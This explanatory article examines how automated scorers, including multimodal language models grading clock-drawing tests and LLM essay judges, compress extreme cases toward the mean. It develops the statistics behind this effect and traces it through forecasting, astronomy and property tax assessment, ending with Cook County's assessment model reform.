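# Regression toward the mean in automated judges and its uneven harms

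## What does it mean to compress the extremes, and why would an accurate scorer do it?

Regression toward the mean is the tendency of cases that are extreme on one imperfect measure to be less extreme on another. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s, when he found that the children of very tall or very short parents were, on average, closer to ordinary height than their parents. The pattern needs no biological cause and appears wherever two measures of the same thing agree only in part, as a machine's score and the truth do. Learned systems now grade essays, sort patients by urgency, rate text for harmfulness and estimate how capable other AI systems are. If their scores regress toward the mean, the most dangerous item in a batch is rated only fairly dangerous, and the most capable only fairly capable. The best-studied case is property tax assessment, which tends to overvalue cheap homes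 and undervalue expensive ones.

In the clock-drawing test, a patient draws a clock face set to ten past eleven, and a clinician grades the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low grades can point to cognitive impairment. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, gave 597 of these drawings, about a hundred at each grade, to several language models that accept images, along with the written grading scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, came within one point of the human grade 92% of the time, about as often as an image model trained specifically for the task (91%). But its errors at both ends of the scale tended toward the middle. Of the 97 drawings with a human grade of 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a grade of 1. Of the 100 with a human grade of 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly.

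Better prompting helped only somewhat. When the researchers first showed GPT-5 thirty graded drawings, five for each grade, its hit rate on the best drawings rose from 22% to 52%, but on the worst ones only from 35% to 41%. (On the cut that Zhang and colleagues use for screening, where 3 or below suggests impairment, a slip from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 4 changes nobody's result. It would matter to anyone who used the grade to judge how bad the impairment is.)

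Zhang and colleagues think this is a scoring habit rather than a failure of perception. They point out that GPT-5 could award the top grade, since it gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 drawings that humans graded 4, yet it gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that humans graded 5. That evidence seems to point the other way, because those rates are roughly what we would see if GPT-5 could not tell a 4 from a 5 at all. They also suggest that training on human preferences may have passed on human raters' dislike of extreme grades, and perhaps it has. But there is a simpler explanation to consider first. A scorer with imperfect information will pull extreme cases inward even when it makes the best possible use of that information, and we can calculate how much of the pull this explains.

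### Severity, compression and calibration

A *scorer* here means any learned system that gives a case a number or a grade, such as a model that values houses, a reward model (which rates an AI system's answers during training), or a language model acting as a judge. The *reference* is the measurement researchers check the score against, such as a sale price or a human grade. References also contain errors, which can make a scorer appear to compress the extremes when it doesn't.

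One kind of scoring error is *severity*, a scorer's constant tendency to rate low or high across all cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay graders, measures it as the average distance between the judge's scores and the human ones. On one public set of essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range or less, while the language-model judges differed among themselves by 15% to 33%.

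*Compression* is a separate fault from severity. Scores are compressed if they rise by less than one unit for each unit of true value, so that high cases score too low and low cases too high. If the average score of cases with true value $t$ is written as a straight line, $a + bt$, severity shifts the whole line up or down, while compression makes it flatter. The *compression slope* is $b$, the slope from a regression of scores on true values. A slope of 1 means no compression, and anything below 1 means some. A teacher who takes ten points off every essay is severe but has a slope of exactly 1. A teacher who gives every essay between 60 and 70 has a slope near zero, whatever the class average. Researchers who study human raters use an older term, *central tendency*, for the second teacher's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale.

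Correlation, the statistic most often quoted for automated graders, doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores or compression toward the average. Adding ten points to every score, or halving every score's distance from the average, leaves the correlation with the reference unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes this point about severity, noting that a correlation of 0.52 is equally consistent with a judge that scores 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale and one that scores 190 points below them.

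A scorer is *calibrated* if the cases it gives a particular score have, on average, a true value equal to that score. For example, the houses that a calibrated valuation model values at $300,000 sell for $300,000 on average. A calibrated scorer can still compress the extremes, and most of the confusion in this subject comes from the impression that it can't.

### Sorting by truth and sorting by score

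Someone worried about extreme cases may want to know what scores the truly extreme cases receive, which they can find by grouping cases by true value and averaging the scores in each group. Or they may want to know the true values of the cases that received extreme scores, which they can find by grouping cases by score and averaging the true values. The two methods routinely give different answers on the same data.

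GPT-5's grading of the clock drawings looks different depending on whether the drawings are sorted by human grade or by GPT-5's grade. Of the 97 drawings that humans graded 0, GPT-5 gave a 0 to only about 34. But the drawings it did grade 0 included just 2 with a human grade of 1. A clinician who checked only GPT-5's zeros would find almost no errors, because the drawings that should have been there had been graded 1.

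The share of true zeros among the drawings that GPT-5 scores as 1 depends on who took the test. Zhang and colleagues built their sample with equal numbers at each grade, but in the full test set they sampled from, fewer than one drawing in a hundred had a human grade of 0. In an ordinary clinic, true zeros would therefore make up a much smaller share of GPT-5's 1s than they did in the study. GPT-5 would still score a true 0 the same way in both places. For a fixed scorer, the mix of cases changes what a given score means, but not the scores that a given kind of case receives.

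Statisticians have long warned against confusing accuracy across all cases with accuracy on extreme ones. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulates an outcome in which a third of the variation is knowable in advance and the rest is chance. The perfect forecaster reports the knowable part exactly, while the "extremist" adds 2.5 to it every time, for no reason. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the perfect forecaster misses by 1.35 and the extremist by 1.16, so anyone who checked only those cases would pick the worse forecaster.

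People check forecasts mostly after disasters. Lerch and colleagues list newspaper headlines about the financial crisis and missed storms, along with the trial of the Italian scientists who had not warned of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six of them of manslaughter in 2012, and the supreme court acquitted them in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who is judged only after disasters does best by predicting disasters. Like Lerch and colleagues, it advises evaluators to sort cases by forecast rather than by outcome.

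Psychologists found the same problem in human judgment. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) examined two bodies of research that appeared to contradict each other. One sorted people's probability judgments by the objective probability and found them underconfident. The other, on calibration, sorted the objective probabilities by people's judgments and found the judgments overconfident. The same judgments can look underconfident or overconfident depending on how they are sorted.

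The forecasters' advice is right as a test of skill, and it would be a mistake to fire the perfect forecaster in the simulation. But the advice doesn't fully account for harm. A patient whose drawing deserves a 0 can expect the average score that the scorer gives people in the same true condition. If that average is too high, the patient has a legitimate complaint, even though the scorer is blameless and its scores of 0 are well calibrated.

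### The central result

Let $T$ be the true value of a case and $X$ everything the scorer can observe about it. Suppose the scorer reports the average true value of all cases that look like this one:

$$S = E[T \mid X]$$

No other score computed from $X$ has a smaller average squared error, and a model trained to minimize squared error approaches this one. This score is also calibrated, meaning that the cases with score $s$ have an average true value of $s$. This holds because each of those cases belongs to a group of look-alikes whose average true value is $s$. A regression of $T$ on $S$ therefore has slope 1. Since that slope equals $\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)/\mathrm{Var}(S)$, the covariance between score and truth must equal the variance of the scores.

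Now run the regression in the other direction, scores on true values. The covariance is the same and only the denominator changes:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(S)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = R^2$$

*R-squared* is the share of the variation in true values that the scorer's information explains. Unless that information explains all of the variation, R-squared and the compression slope are both below 1.

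Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, derive this for ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line. For cases with true value $t$ in a population with mean $\mu$, the average error is $(R^2 - 1)(t - \mu)$. Predictions are therefore too low on average for cases above the mean and too high for cases below it, and the error grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. Lee and Chen point out that least squares, which textbooks describe as unbiased, is unbiased given the inputs but generally not given the outcome.

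A case is extreme partly because of factors that show up in $X$ and partly because of factors that don't, and the score reflects only the first kind. Most cases at the very top of the true scale also happen to be high on the factors that $X$ misses, so their scores tend to be too low. Cases at the bottom tend to be low on those same factors, which makes their scores too high on average.

Could a cleverer scorer get both slopes right? It could not, and the reason takes one line. For any scorer whatever, calibrated or not, multiply the slope of $S$ on $T$ by the slope of $T$ on $S$:

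$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} \times \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = r^2$$

where $r$ is the correlation between scores and true values. If both slopes are 1, their product is 1, and the correlation has to be perfect. A scorer with imperfect information cannot be calibrated and free of compression at once. Stretching or shrinking the scores moves the fault from one slope to the other and leaves the product alone.

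We can use the same identity to detect excessive compression. If the correlation is 0.8, the two slopes multiply to 0.64, and a calibrated scorer has a compression slope of 0.64. If the measured slope is 0.4 instead, the reverse slope must be 1.6, so cases scored ten points above the mean are on average sixteen points above it. That scorer compresses more than its limited information justifies, and stretching its scale would make it more accurate. This matters particularly for language models. A model that has only been given a grading scale has not been trained to minimize squared error on the task, so its compression slope may not match its R-squared.

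### A worked example

Suppose the true values on a scale follow a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and a best-estimate scorer has an R-squared of 0.64. Its scores then correlate with the true values at 0.8, which would count as very good in most fields that use automated scores.

Cases truly at 80 are three standard deviations above the mean, and about one case in 740 is at or above that level. Their average score is $50 + 0.64 \times 30 = 69.2$. Cases truly at 20 have an average score of $50 - 0.64 \times 30 = 30.8$. Yet the cases *scored* 70 have a true average of 70. Both statements are true because cases near 70 are so much more common than cases near 80. A case that looks like a 70 is nearly always between 58 and 82, and is far more likely to be near the middle of that range than near the top. Occasionally it is an 80 whose worst features were hidden from the scorer.

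The consequences for anyone using a cutoff are larger than the averages suggest. Suppose a clinic sends every case that scores above 70 to a specialist. Cases with a true score of 80 receive scores that scatter around 69.2 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so the clinic fails to refer about 57% of them, even though they are truly ten points above the cutoff and the scorer has no calibration error.

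A scorer could instead report the truth plus random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 7.5 would give the same correlation of 0.8. Because the errors are unrelated to the true value, the compression slope is exactly 1, and cases truly at 80 score 80 on average. The drawback is that when someone sorts cases by score, those with high scores are truly lower than their scores on average, and those with low scores are truly higher.

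| | Best estimate | Truth plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of cases truly at 80 | 69.2 | 80 |
| Average true value of cases scored 80 | 80 | 69.2 |
| Standard deviation of scores (true values: 10) | 8 | 12.5 |
| Average squared error | 36 | 56.25 |
| Cases per million scored 80 or higher (truly there: 1,350) | about 90 | about 8,200 |

The first two rows are mirror images. In the last row, the best-estimate scorer puts only a fifteenth of the right number of cases at 80 or higher, and the noisy scorer puts six times the right number there.

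### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the overrating of top-scored cases the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is likely to be high partly through random error. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each estimate is off by random noise with standard deviation 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

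Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is typical for such options before comparing them. A statistics blog post with the same name, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), mentions a second paper on the problem, published a year later, that also used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

That remedy is compression. Keeping 64% of each score's distance from 50 gives the truth-plus-noise scorer from the table exactly the same scores as the best-estimate scorer. This adjustment protects a buyer from overpaying for the top-scored option, but it also underrates the case with the highest true value. Complaints about the optimizer's curse and about compression may therefore describe the same scorer before and after this correction.

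The two scorers in the table therefore also rank every case identically. If people use the scores only to pick the top hundred cases, compression of this simple kind makes no difference. It matters when the number itself has consequences, as with a fixed cutoff for emergency care or a tax bill proportional to assessed value. It also matters when researchers use predicted outcomes in place of real ones to study the effect of some other factor. Lee and Chen show that the effect they find is the true effect multiplied by the same R-squared, provided that the factor is related to the predictions only through the true outcome. With the numbers above, a treatment that raises true health by 10 points would seem to raise it by 6.4.

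Standard accuracy measures reveal little of this, and some favor compression. In the table, the compressed scorer has the smaller squared error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It compares automated judges with human ratings on several collections, including HelpSteer2, which consists of replies by AI assistants. On HelpSteer2, a baseline that gave a fixed rating regardless of the reply matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while three current language-model judges matched it between 39% and 55% of the time. The baseline's compression slope is zero because its rating doesn't change with the quality of the reply, but a leaderboard sorted by exact agreement would rank it above all three judges.

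### Noisy inputs

Astronomers see the same pattern when they train models to infer a star's properties, such as its iron content, from its spectrum. The predictions tend to be too low for the highest values and too high for the lowest. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (Ting, 2025) shows that noise in the inputs is enough to cause this, even without the problems many in the field had blamed, which were inaccurate training labels or too few training examples at the extremes.

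In the simplest version the truth follows a line, $y = \beta x$, but the model sees only $x$ plus measurement noise. The noise is unrelated to $y$, so it adds nothing to the covariance between input and output. It does add to the variance of the input. On a graph, the points spread out sideways without spreading out vertically, and the line that fits them best is shallower than the true one. The fitted slope is $\beta$ multiplied by

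$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_x^2/\sigma_{\text{range}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_{\text{range}}^2$ the variance of the true inputs. Ting's name for the effect is attenuation bias, and predictions on new cases shrink by the same factor. If the true inputs vary ten times as much as the noise, $\lambda$ is 0.99 and hardly anyone would notice. At three times it is 0.90. When noise and signal are equally large it is 0.50, and half of every extreme case's distance from the average disappears. Curved relationships fare worse: at the ratio of ten, a quadratic term keeps about 96% of its strength and a cubic one about 92%.

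The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. More data lets a model locate the best-fitting line more precisely, but that line is itself shallow. Ting's simulations still showed compression with evenly spread true values and perfect labels, so neither uneven data nor label errors caused it. A larger model does not remove the compression either. In a follow-up, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a small neural network with over 4,000 adjustable parameters on the same problem, and its predictions followed the same curve as a straight-line fit. Changing the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting, made no difference.

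In Ting's one-input setup, the share of variation in $y$ that the noisy input explains is exactly $\lambda$. His formula is therefore the R-squared result for the special case in which measurement noise is the only source of error, so it doesn't describe a second cause of compression.

Whether to call the shallow line "biased" depends on its use. It has the wrong slope for the physical law, so an astronomer who wants to compare results with theory has to correct it. But for a new star with an equally noisy spectrum, it predicts $y$ with a smaller squared error than any other straight line. It stops being the best predictor if conditions change. A model trained on noisy inputs and then given clean ones will keep shrinking its predictions to allow for noise that is no longer there.

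More information about each case does reduce the compression. With noise as large as the signal, one reading gives a slope of 0.50, the average of four independent readings gives 0.80, and the average of nine gives 0.90. Ting finds something similar in simulated spectra with noise at about a tenth of the total light, where ten informative points along the spectrum gave a slope of 0.63 and a hundred gave 0.85. The slope rises because all the points respond to the same iron content but have unrelated errors, which partly cancel. Adding inputs did not raise the slope when each one carried a separate piece of the answer.

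The equivalent for automated judging is a panel of several models, but their errors are strongly related, and averaging leaves most of a shared error in place. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the mistakes that one automated judge, a commercial classifier named Jev, made with the most confidence. Language-model judges repeated the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

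Ting finds that scatter in the labels doesn't affect the slope, because positive and negative errors average out. When the labels describe essays or patients, this holds only if the scatter really is error. Two patients may have identical charts while one of them has a blood clot that no recorded symptom reveals. That difference is real but missing from the inputs, so it lowers the slope further. If noise in the inputs would bring the slope to 0.8 by itself, and even noiseless inputs would explain only 80% of the real variation, the compression slope is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, the figure in the worked example. Removing all the noise from the charts would raise it only to 0.8.

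## What has property tax assessment found?

Tax assessors have long had to value homes without much of the relevant information. Most homes sell rarely, so a county assessor has to estimate each home's price from a few recorded features, such as floor area, age and number of bedrooms. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 survey in which only 16% of assessors' offices used a statistical model of sale prices. The rest mostly used tables that put a price on each feature, or picked comparable sales by hand. All of these methods more or less average over homes with similar recorded features. Buyers know far more, because they can walk through the house and hire an inspector, whereas an assessor needs the owner's permission to go inside.

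The estimate matters because it sets each owner's share of a fixed total. If a town wants to raise $R$ from its homeowners, owner $i$ pays

$$T_i = R \times \frac{A_i}{\sum_j A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is the assessed value of that owner's home. Uniform severity drops out of this formula. In 2006, for example, Chicago's assessor valued homes at an average of 9.4% of their sale prices when the law called for 16%, according to McMillen (2011), in *Assessment Regressivity*. A shortfall that is the same for every home doesn't change how homeowners split the bill among themselves.

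Compressing assessments toward the average shifts tax from expensive homes to cheap ones. Suppose a town has two homes, worth $100,000 and $300,000, and needs to raise $4,000 in property tax. In proportion to value, the owners owe $1,000 and $3,000. If the assessor values the homes at $150,000 and $250,000 instead, they owe $1,500 and $2,500. The owner of the cheaper home then pays 1.5% of its true value, while the other owner pays 0.83%.

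Researchers divide a home's assessed value by its sale price to get the *assessment ratio*. They call assessments *regressive* when these ratios fall as property value rises. Regressivity violates *vertical equity*, the requirement that a tax be proportional to a home's value.

### The national pattern

In *Reassessing the Property Tax*, Berry (2021) computed assessment ratios for 26 million home sales in about 2,600 counties from 2007 to 2016. He left out California, which reassesses a home when it sells rather than at regular intervals. Within the same jurisdiction, the cheapest tenth of homes had on average twice the assessment ratio of the most expensive tenth.

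Berry also regressed the logarithm of the ratio on the logarithm of the price. The slope was −0.34, so a home that sells for twice as much as another in the same county and year has an assessment ratio about 21% lower. Because the log of the ratio is log assessed value minus log price, this is equivalent to a compression slope of 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. Tax bills followed the same pattern, with a slope of −0.37.

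In Chicago, 1,015 homes sold for exactly $100,000 over roughly the same years, and the assessor had valued them at $151,585 on average. Another 149 sold for exactly $1 million, and the assessor had valued those at $647,030.

Later studies also found the pattern nearly everywhere. Smith and colleagues used another 26 million sales, from 2018 to 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties, and found regressive assessments in 98% of counties on the same logarithmic measure. McMillen and Singh (2026), in *Assessment Regressivity and the Homestead Exemption*, found at least some regressivity in 92.3% of 9,091 municipalities. These findings aren't fully independent, because all three teams bought their data from the same vendor, CoreLogic (now Cotality), and Berry is one of Smith's co-authors.

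They also share a weakness, which is that they all compare the assessor's value with what one particular buyer happened to pay.

### Luck in the sale price

Two identical neighboring homes might each be worth $100,000 but sell for different prices, one for $105,000 because its seller bargained well and the other for $95,000. An assessor who valued both at $100,000 would seem to have overvalued the cheaper one and undervalued the more expensive one. Random variation in prices therefore looks like regressivity even when the assessor has made no mistake.

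Berry argues that random variation in sale prices is too small to explain the pattern. He simulated assessors who are always right and sale prices that vary at random around the true value. Variation of 10% of the price produced a slope of only −0.02, and it took 35% to 40% to match the real data. He also looked at 1.7 million homes that sold twice, at least three years apart, and found that the first sale price predicted the second better than the assessed value did. If the gap between the first price and the assessed value were pure luck, the first price would not have helped predict the second once he had accounted for the assessed value, so some of what assessors miss is a lasting feature of the home.

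Berry's other approach was to sort homes by the characteristics of their census tract (a small area used for statistics) instead of by individual prices, because one seller's bargaining skill has nothing to do with the neighborhood's income or education. Homes in tracts with lower home values still had higher assessment ratios, but the slopes were much smaller. They could be smaller because part of the original slope was noise, but also because assessors often misjudge differences in value between homes in the same tract.

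The choice matters even more in individual counties. When Berry used individual sale prices, 1,701 of the 1,749 counties with at least 1,000 sales had a negative slope. When he used the tract's median home value instead, only 1,193 (68%) did, and 172 had a statistically significant positive slope. The 98% figure from Smith and colleagues is based on individual sale prices, so it probably overstates how many counties compress values. Berry thinks the true share lies between his two counts.

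Amornsiripanitch, in *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, tried to remove the luck from sale prices. He compared single-family homes only with others that have the same official tax rate and public services. Using each home's own sale price, he got a slope of −0.32, close to Berry's. He then replaced that price with one predicted from other sales in the same tract, excluding those in the home's immediate neighborhood, since a lucky bargain on one street shouldn't affect prices several streets away. The slope shrank to −0.079, and he concludes that about three-quarters of the apparent regressivity is noise. At the remaining slope, the owner of a $100,000 home still pays about 20% more tax per dollar of home value than the owner of a $1 million home.

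| How the researcher measured a home's value | Slope of log ratio on log value | Compression slope | Drop in ratio when value doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sale price (Berry) | −0.34 | 0.66 | 21% |
| Median sale price in its tract (Berry) | about −0.17 | about 0.83 | about 11% |
| Value predicted from tract demographics (Berry) | −0.11 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Price predicted from sales elsewhere in the tract (Amornsiripanitch) | −0.079 | 0.92 | 5% |

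Luck probably explains less than three-quarters of the measured regressivity. Amornsiripanitch's method also discards whatever distinguishes a home from others in its part of town, such as a renovated kitchen or a leaking roof. These are the details an assessor is least likely to know about. In his data, the most expensive tenth of homes in a tax area sell for a little over five times as much as the cheapest tenth. By a rough calculation, luck could then account for the difference between −0.079 and −0.32 only if sale prices routinely differed from homes' true values by 20% to 25%, which seems high for ordinary sales on the open market. Amornsiripanitch also calls his figure a likely lower bound, because his sample has little data from places where few homes sell, and earlier researchers found more regressive assessments there.

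So the true compression slope is probably between 0.66 and 0.92, and no one has narrowed the range further. Even compression at the mild end of that range changes tax bills noticeably. Amornsiripanitch estimates that the median owner in the cheapest tenth of homes nationally overpays by $234 a year, or 28% of the tax bill, while the median owner in the most expensive 1% underpays by $1,505, or 6%.

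### Missing information

Berry mostly blames gaps in assessors' data and the way they model the data they have. Assessors' records rarely mention a chef's kitchen or a spa-like bathroom, so two homes with the same age and floor area get the same assessed value but sell for quite different prices.

Berry found that assessed values explained only 46% of the variation in sale prices in the average county. The figure was below 25% in a quarter of counties and above 67% in another quarter. Random variation in prices can't account for much of the shortfall, because in his simulations assessed values still explained 90% even when prices varied randomly by 20%.

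Amornsiripanitch showed that if an assessor's values come from an ordinary regression of log prices, the slope of the log assessment-to-price ratio on log price equals $R^2 - 1$. This is the earlier result about best-estimate scorers, whose compression slope equals $R^2$, restated for property tax. It predicts that assessments will be most regressive where the available information explains prices worst.

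He tested the prediction on about 11,000 combinations of tax area and year, and it held. But it would also hold if prices were noisier in some places than in others, so he added a more specific test. Four basic features of the house (bedrooms, bathrooms, living area and age) explained 41% of the variation in prices on average, and adding neighborhood characteristics raised that to 54%. If assessors tend to leave out neighborhood characteristics, assessments should be more regressive where those characteristics explain the most additional variation. He found this pattern, and it held after he corrected for luck.

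To see how much of the regressivity came from valuation methods, he replaced the assessor's estimate with the home's previous sale price, if it was no more than five years old, updated with a local price index. That price reflects details such as the state of the kitchen and roof, because an earlier buyer saw them. In this sample the slope, corrected for luck, was −0.05 with the assessors' values. It was −0.031 once he dropped homes with outdated or legally capped values, and 0.007, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when he switched to the updated sale prices. He therefore attributes 62% of the real regressivity to valuation methods and 38% to infrequent reappraisal, which includes the caps.

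That split is tentative, because the drop from −0.05 to −0.031 is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty. A 2021 draft by Amornsiripanitch also split the causes differently, attributing 30% of the *observed* regressivity to valuation methods and less than 10% to infrequent reappraisal. Valuation methods are the larger cause in both versions.

### Does better information fix it?

If missing information is the main cause, a model given more information about each home should be both more accurate and less regressive. Smith and colleagues tested this by building two models for each of 2,059 counties. The sparse model used three property features, usually drawn from basics such as construction quality, square footage, number of stories and year built. The rich model added the vendor's other features, which numbered from one to twelve depending on the county. Both were linear regressions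 that drop weak predictors. The researchers fitted them to earlier sales and tested them on sales from the most recent year.

Accuracy and fairness both changed by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties. In 907 of those, both improved. Smith and colleagues think the one exception may be a fluke. (They measured accuracy by the average percentage error, and fairness by a standard statistic that compares the ratios of cheap and expensive homes.)

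A second experiment started from the values that assessors actually use. One model predicted sale prices from the assessor's value and the date of sale. The other also used public Census data on the surrounding blocks, such as income, education, unemployment and household structure, but not race. The experiment excluded the 17 states that cap increases in assessed value, leaving 1,619 counties. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 of them, and both improved in 229. The Census data tended to spread the values further apart, lowering those of cheap homes and raising those of expensive ones.

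Models fitted to predict prices come close to being best-estimate scorers, so extra information should improve accuracy and fairness together. This makes the near-unanimity less surprising. The more useful finding may be that in 85% of the counties in the Census experiment, the researchers couldn't detect a change in both measures from the extra data.

They also show that accuracy gains need not bring fairness gains. If models A and B have the same average error, replacing A with B changes the compression slope $b$ by

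$$b_B - b_A = \frac{(\mathrm{Var}_B - \mathrm{Var}_A) - (\mathrm{MSE}_B - \mathrm{MSE}_A)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_A$ and $\mathrm{Var}_B$ are the variances of the two models' scores, $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the average squared error and $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ is the variance of the true values. For property, all of these are in logarithms. (The published formula omits the division by $\mathrm{Var}(T)$, which affects the size of the change but not its direction.)

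A smaller error raises the slope, but a narrower spread of scores lowers it. If model B is more accurate mainly because its scores stay closer to the middle, compression gets worse. This happens in the earlier worked example when the best estimate replaces truth plus noise, because the variance of the scores falls by more than the squared error does. A county that replaced erratic hand valuations with a careful model could therefore make its assessments both more accurate and more regressive.

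### Outdated values, caps, appeals and bribes

Assessed values also go out of date. Fifteen states require reassessment only every five or six years, and ten have no rule about it. The effect on fairness depends on the market. In Detroit, prices collapsed during the Great Recession, most of all in poor neighborhoods, while assessed values barely fell. By 2010, the average home in the cheapest fifth of sales sold for $1,700 and had an assessed value of $41,000, according to research that Berry cites.

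The opposite happened in the southern suburbs of Chicago. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) found that prices in the cheapest neighborhoods there nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while prices in the most expensive ones rose by about a quarter. Assessments became fairer even though the 2017 values were still in force, with the slope of log ratio on log price going from −0.46 to −0.38.

Caps on yearly increases similarly hold assessed values below the market where prices rise fastest. New York City limits increases on small homes to 6% a year and 20% over five years. As a result, median assessment ratios for these homes are 2.1% in Manhattan, where prices have boomed, and 5.2% in Staten Island. *Report Finds New Homebuyers in Some Cities Pay Double the Property Taxes* (McGeehan, 2026) describes cities where caps leave new buyers paying twice as much tax as their neighbors. But caps can't be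 the main cause of regressivity nationally, because Berry found no significant difference in regressivity between states with caps and states without them.

Berry found that assessed values in Cook County, which contains Chicago, were regressive before anyone appealed and only slightly more so afterward. Amornsiripanitch measured a slope of −0.503 before appeals and −0.506 after. Appeals are often blamed for regressivity because owners of expensive homes file more of them, and Cook County is a good place to test this because it processed 166,000 appeals in 2015, while New York City processed 53,000.

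Some assessors have been corrupt. Smith and colleagues recount that assessors in Cook County took bribes to lower the assessed values of expensive properties. In Edwards, Mississippi, after Black residents organized boycotts in 1966, the assessor raised the assessed values of Black-owned homes by ten times as much as those of white-owned homes. These are the worst abuses in the literature, but they can't explain why a mild version of the same pattern appears in most of the country.

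Of these causes, missing information applies most directly to a learned scorer. A model that rates medical urgency from a chart is much like an assessor who has never been inside the house. Any model that stays in use while the world changes can also make errors like those from outdated property values, but these errors can go in either direction and aren't regression toward the mean. Caps, appeals and bribes are causes of compression specific to taxation, because they change an estimate after someone has made it or override it.

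Most assessors' offices don't use learned models, which limits the comparison with automated judges. National figures combine assessments made with price tables, hand-picked comparable sales and regressions. Few offices disclose which method they use, though Cook County does, and it has changed its method.

### Cook County changes its model

Researchers had documented regressive assessments in Chicago since the 1970s, but for years little came of their findings. Joseph Berrios, the assessor until 2018, also chaired the county's Democratic Party, and some of the state's most powerful politicians ran law firms that specialized in property tax appeals.

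According to Liu, the office under Berrios fitted a separate linear regression to each township. Every home in a township got the same price per square foot or per bedroom, whether its street was rich or poor. This pulled values toward the middle. Staff then adjusted individual values by hand but kept no proper record of how often or by how much, and the office refused public records requests about the method.

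McMillen examined Chicago's 2006 assessments and found that assessment ratios hardly changed for homes between about $250,000 and $800,000. Most of the regressivity was among the cheapest homes, where ratios were higher on average and much more erratic. In neighboring DuPage County, ratios declined steadily above about $100,000. Chicago's pattern was therefore not simple linear compression, and a single slope would have hidden the difference between the two counties. The erratic ratios also meant that two Chicago neighbors with equally cheap homes could get very different tax bills.

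In 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* published a series on the problem, and Berrios lost the following year's election to Fritz Kaegi, an asset manager. By then, according to Route Fifty's *How One County Fixed Its Broken Property Tax System* (2023), the office was overvaluing roughly 70% of homes, and the least expensive homes were taxed at nearly twice the rate of the most expensive.

Kaegi's office still modeled each township separately in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 it switched to a single model for the whole county, using gradient-boosted trees. This method adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The new model also used much more information about location, including Census data, walkability, flood risk, airport noise and distance to transit. The office published the code and the data.

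Because the county reassesses a third of its territory each year, the new model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu used this schedule as a natural experiment, comparing changes in Chicago with changes in areas that did not yet have the new model. In 2020 Chicago's slope was about −0.43. The reassessment raised it by 0.216, which removed about half of the measured regressivity, and the gain lasted through 2022. The average error in assessed values fell from 40% to 28%, with the largest improvements at the two ends of the price range. In Liu's example, the assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which would save its owner about $660 a year.

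With only three regions, the estimate is fairly uncertain (the p-value is 0.03 or 0.08, depending on the specification). Luck in sale prices is less of a worry here than in the national studies because it makes the slope look worse both before and after the reform, so it can't produce an improvement. If luck accounted for part of the original −0.43, the reform removed more than half of the real regressivity.

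The 2021 values also went through an extra step meant to prevent regressivity. The office sorted each township's homes into fifths by predicted value and, where there were enough recent sales, shifted each fifth by its typical gap between prediction and price. Liu can't separate the effect of this step from that of the model and the new data, and describes the result as the effect of the whole reform.

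The gain was not repeated in the suburbs. In the north, the old values were already fairly accurate, and the new model lowered the average error only from 17.1% to 15.9%. In the south, the measured effect on the slope was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. Rising prices in cheap neighborhoods had already corrected part of the problem there. The model had learned from that boom, so when prices stalled in 2023, its values were too high in the neighborhoods where prices had risen fastest. Conclusions about the model therefore depend on where it is evaluated, because it appeared to succeed in Chicago but had no clear effect in the southern suburbs.

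Berry has since evaluated the county's assessments for 2019 to 2024. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025) quotes him as finding that the administration had "dramatically reduced" the earlier regressivity. The Real Deal's *Chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes to unfair system* (2025) reports that fairness among homes is now within industry standards, although the office values homes as a whole below their sale prices. This undervaluation is a matter of severity, and it affects how the tax is divided between homes and businesses more than how it is divided among homeowners.

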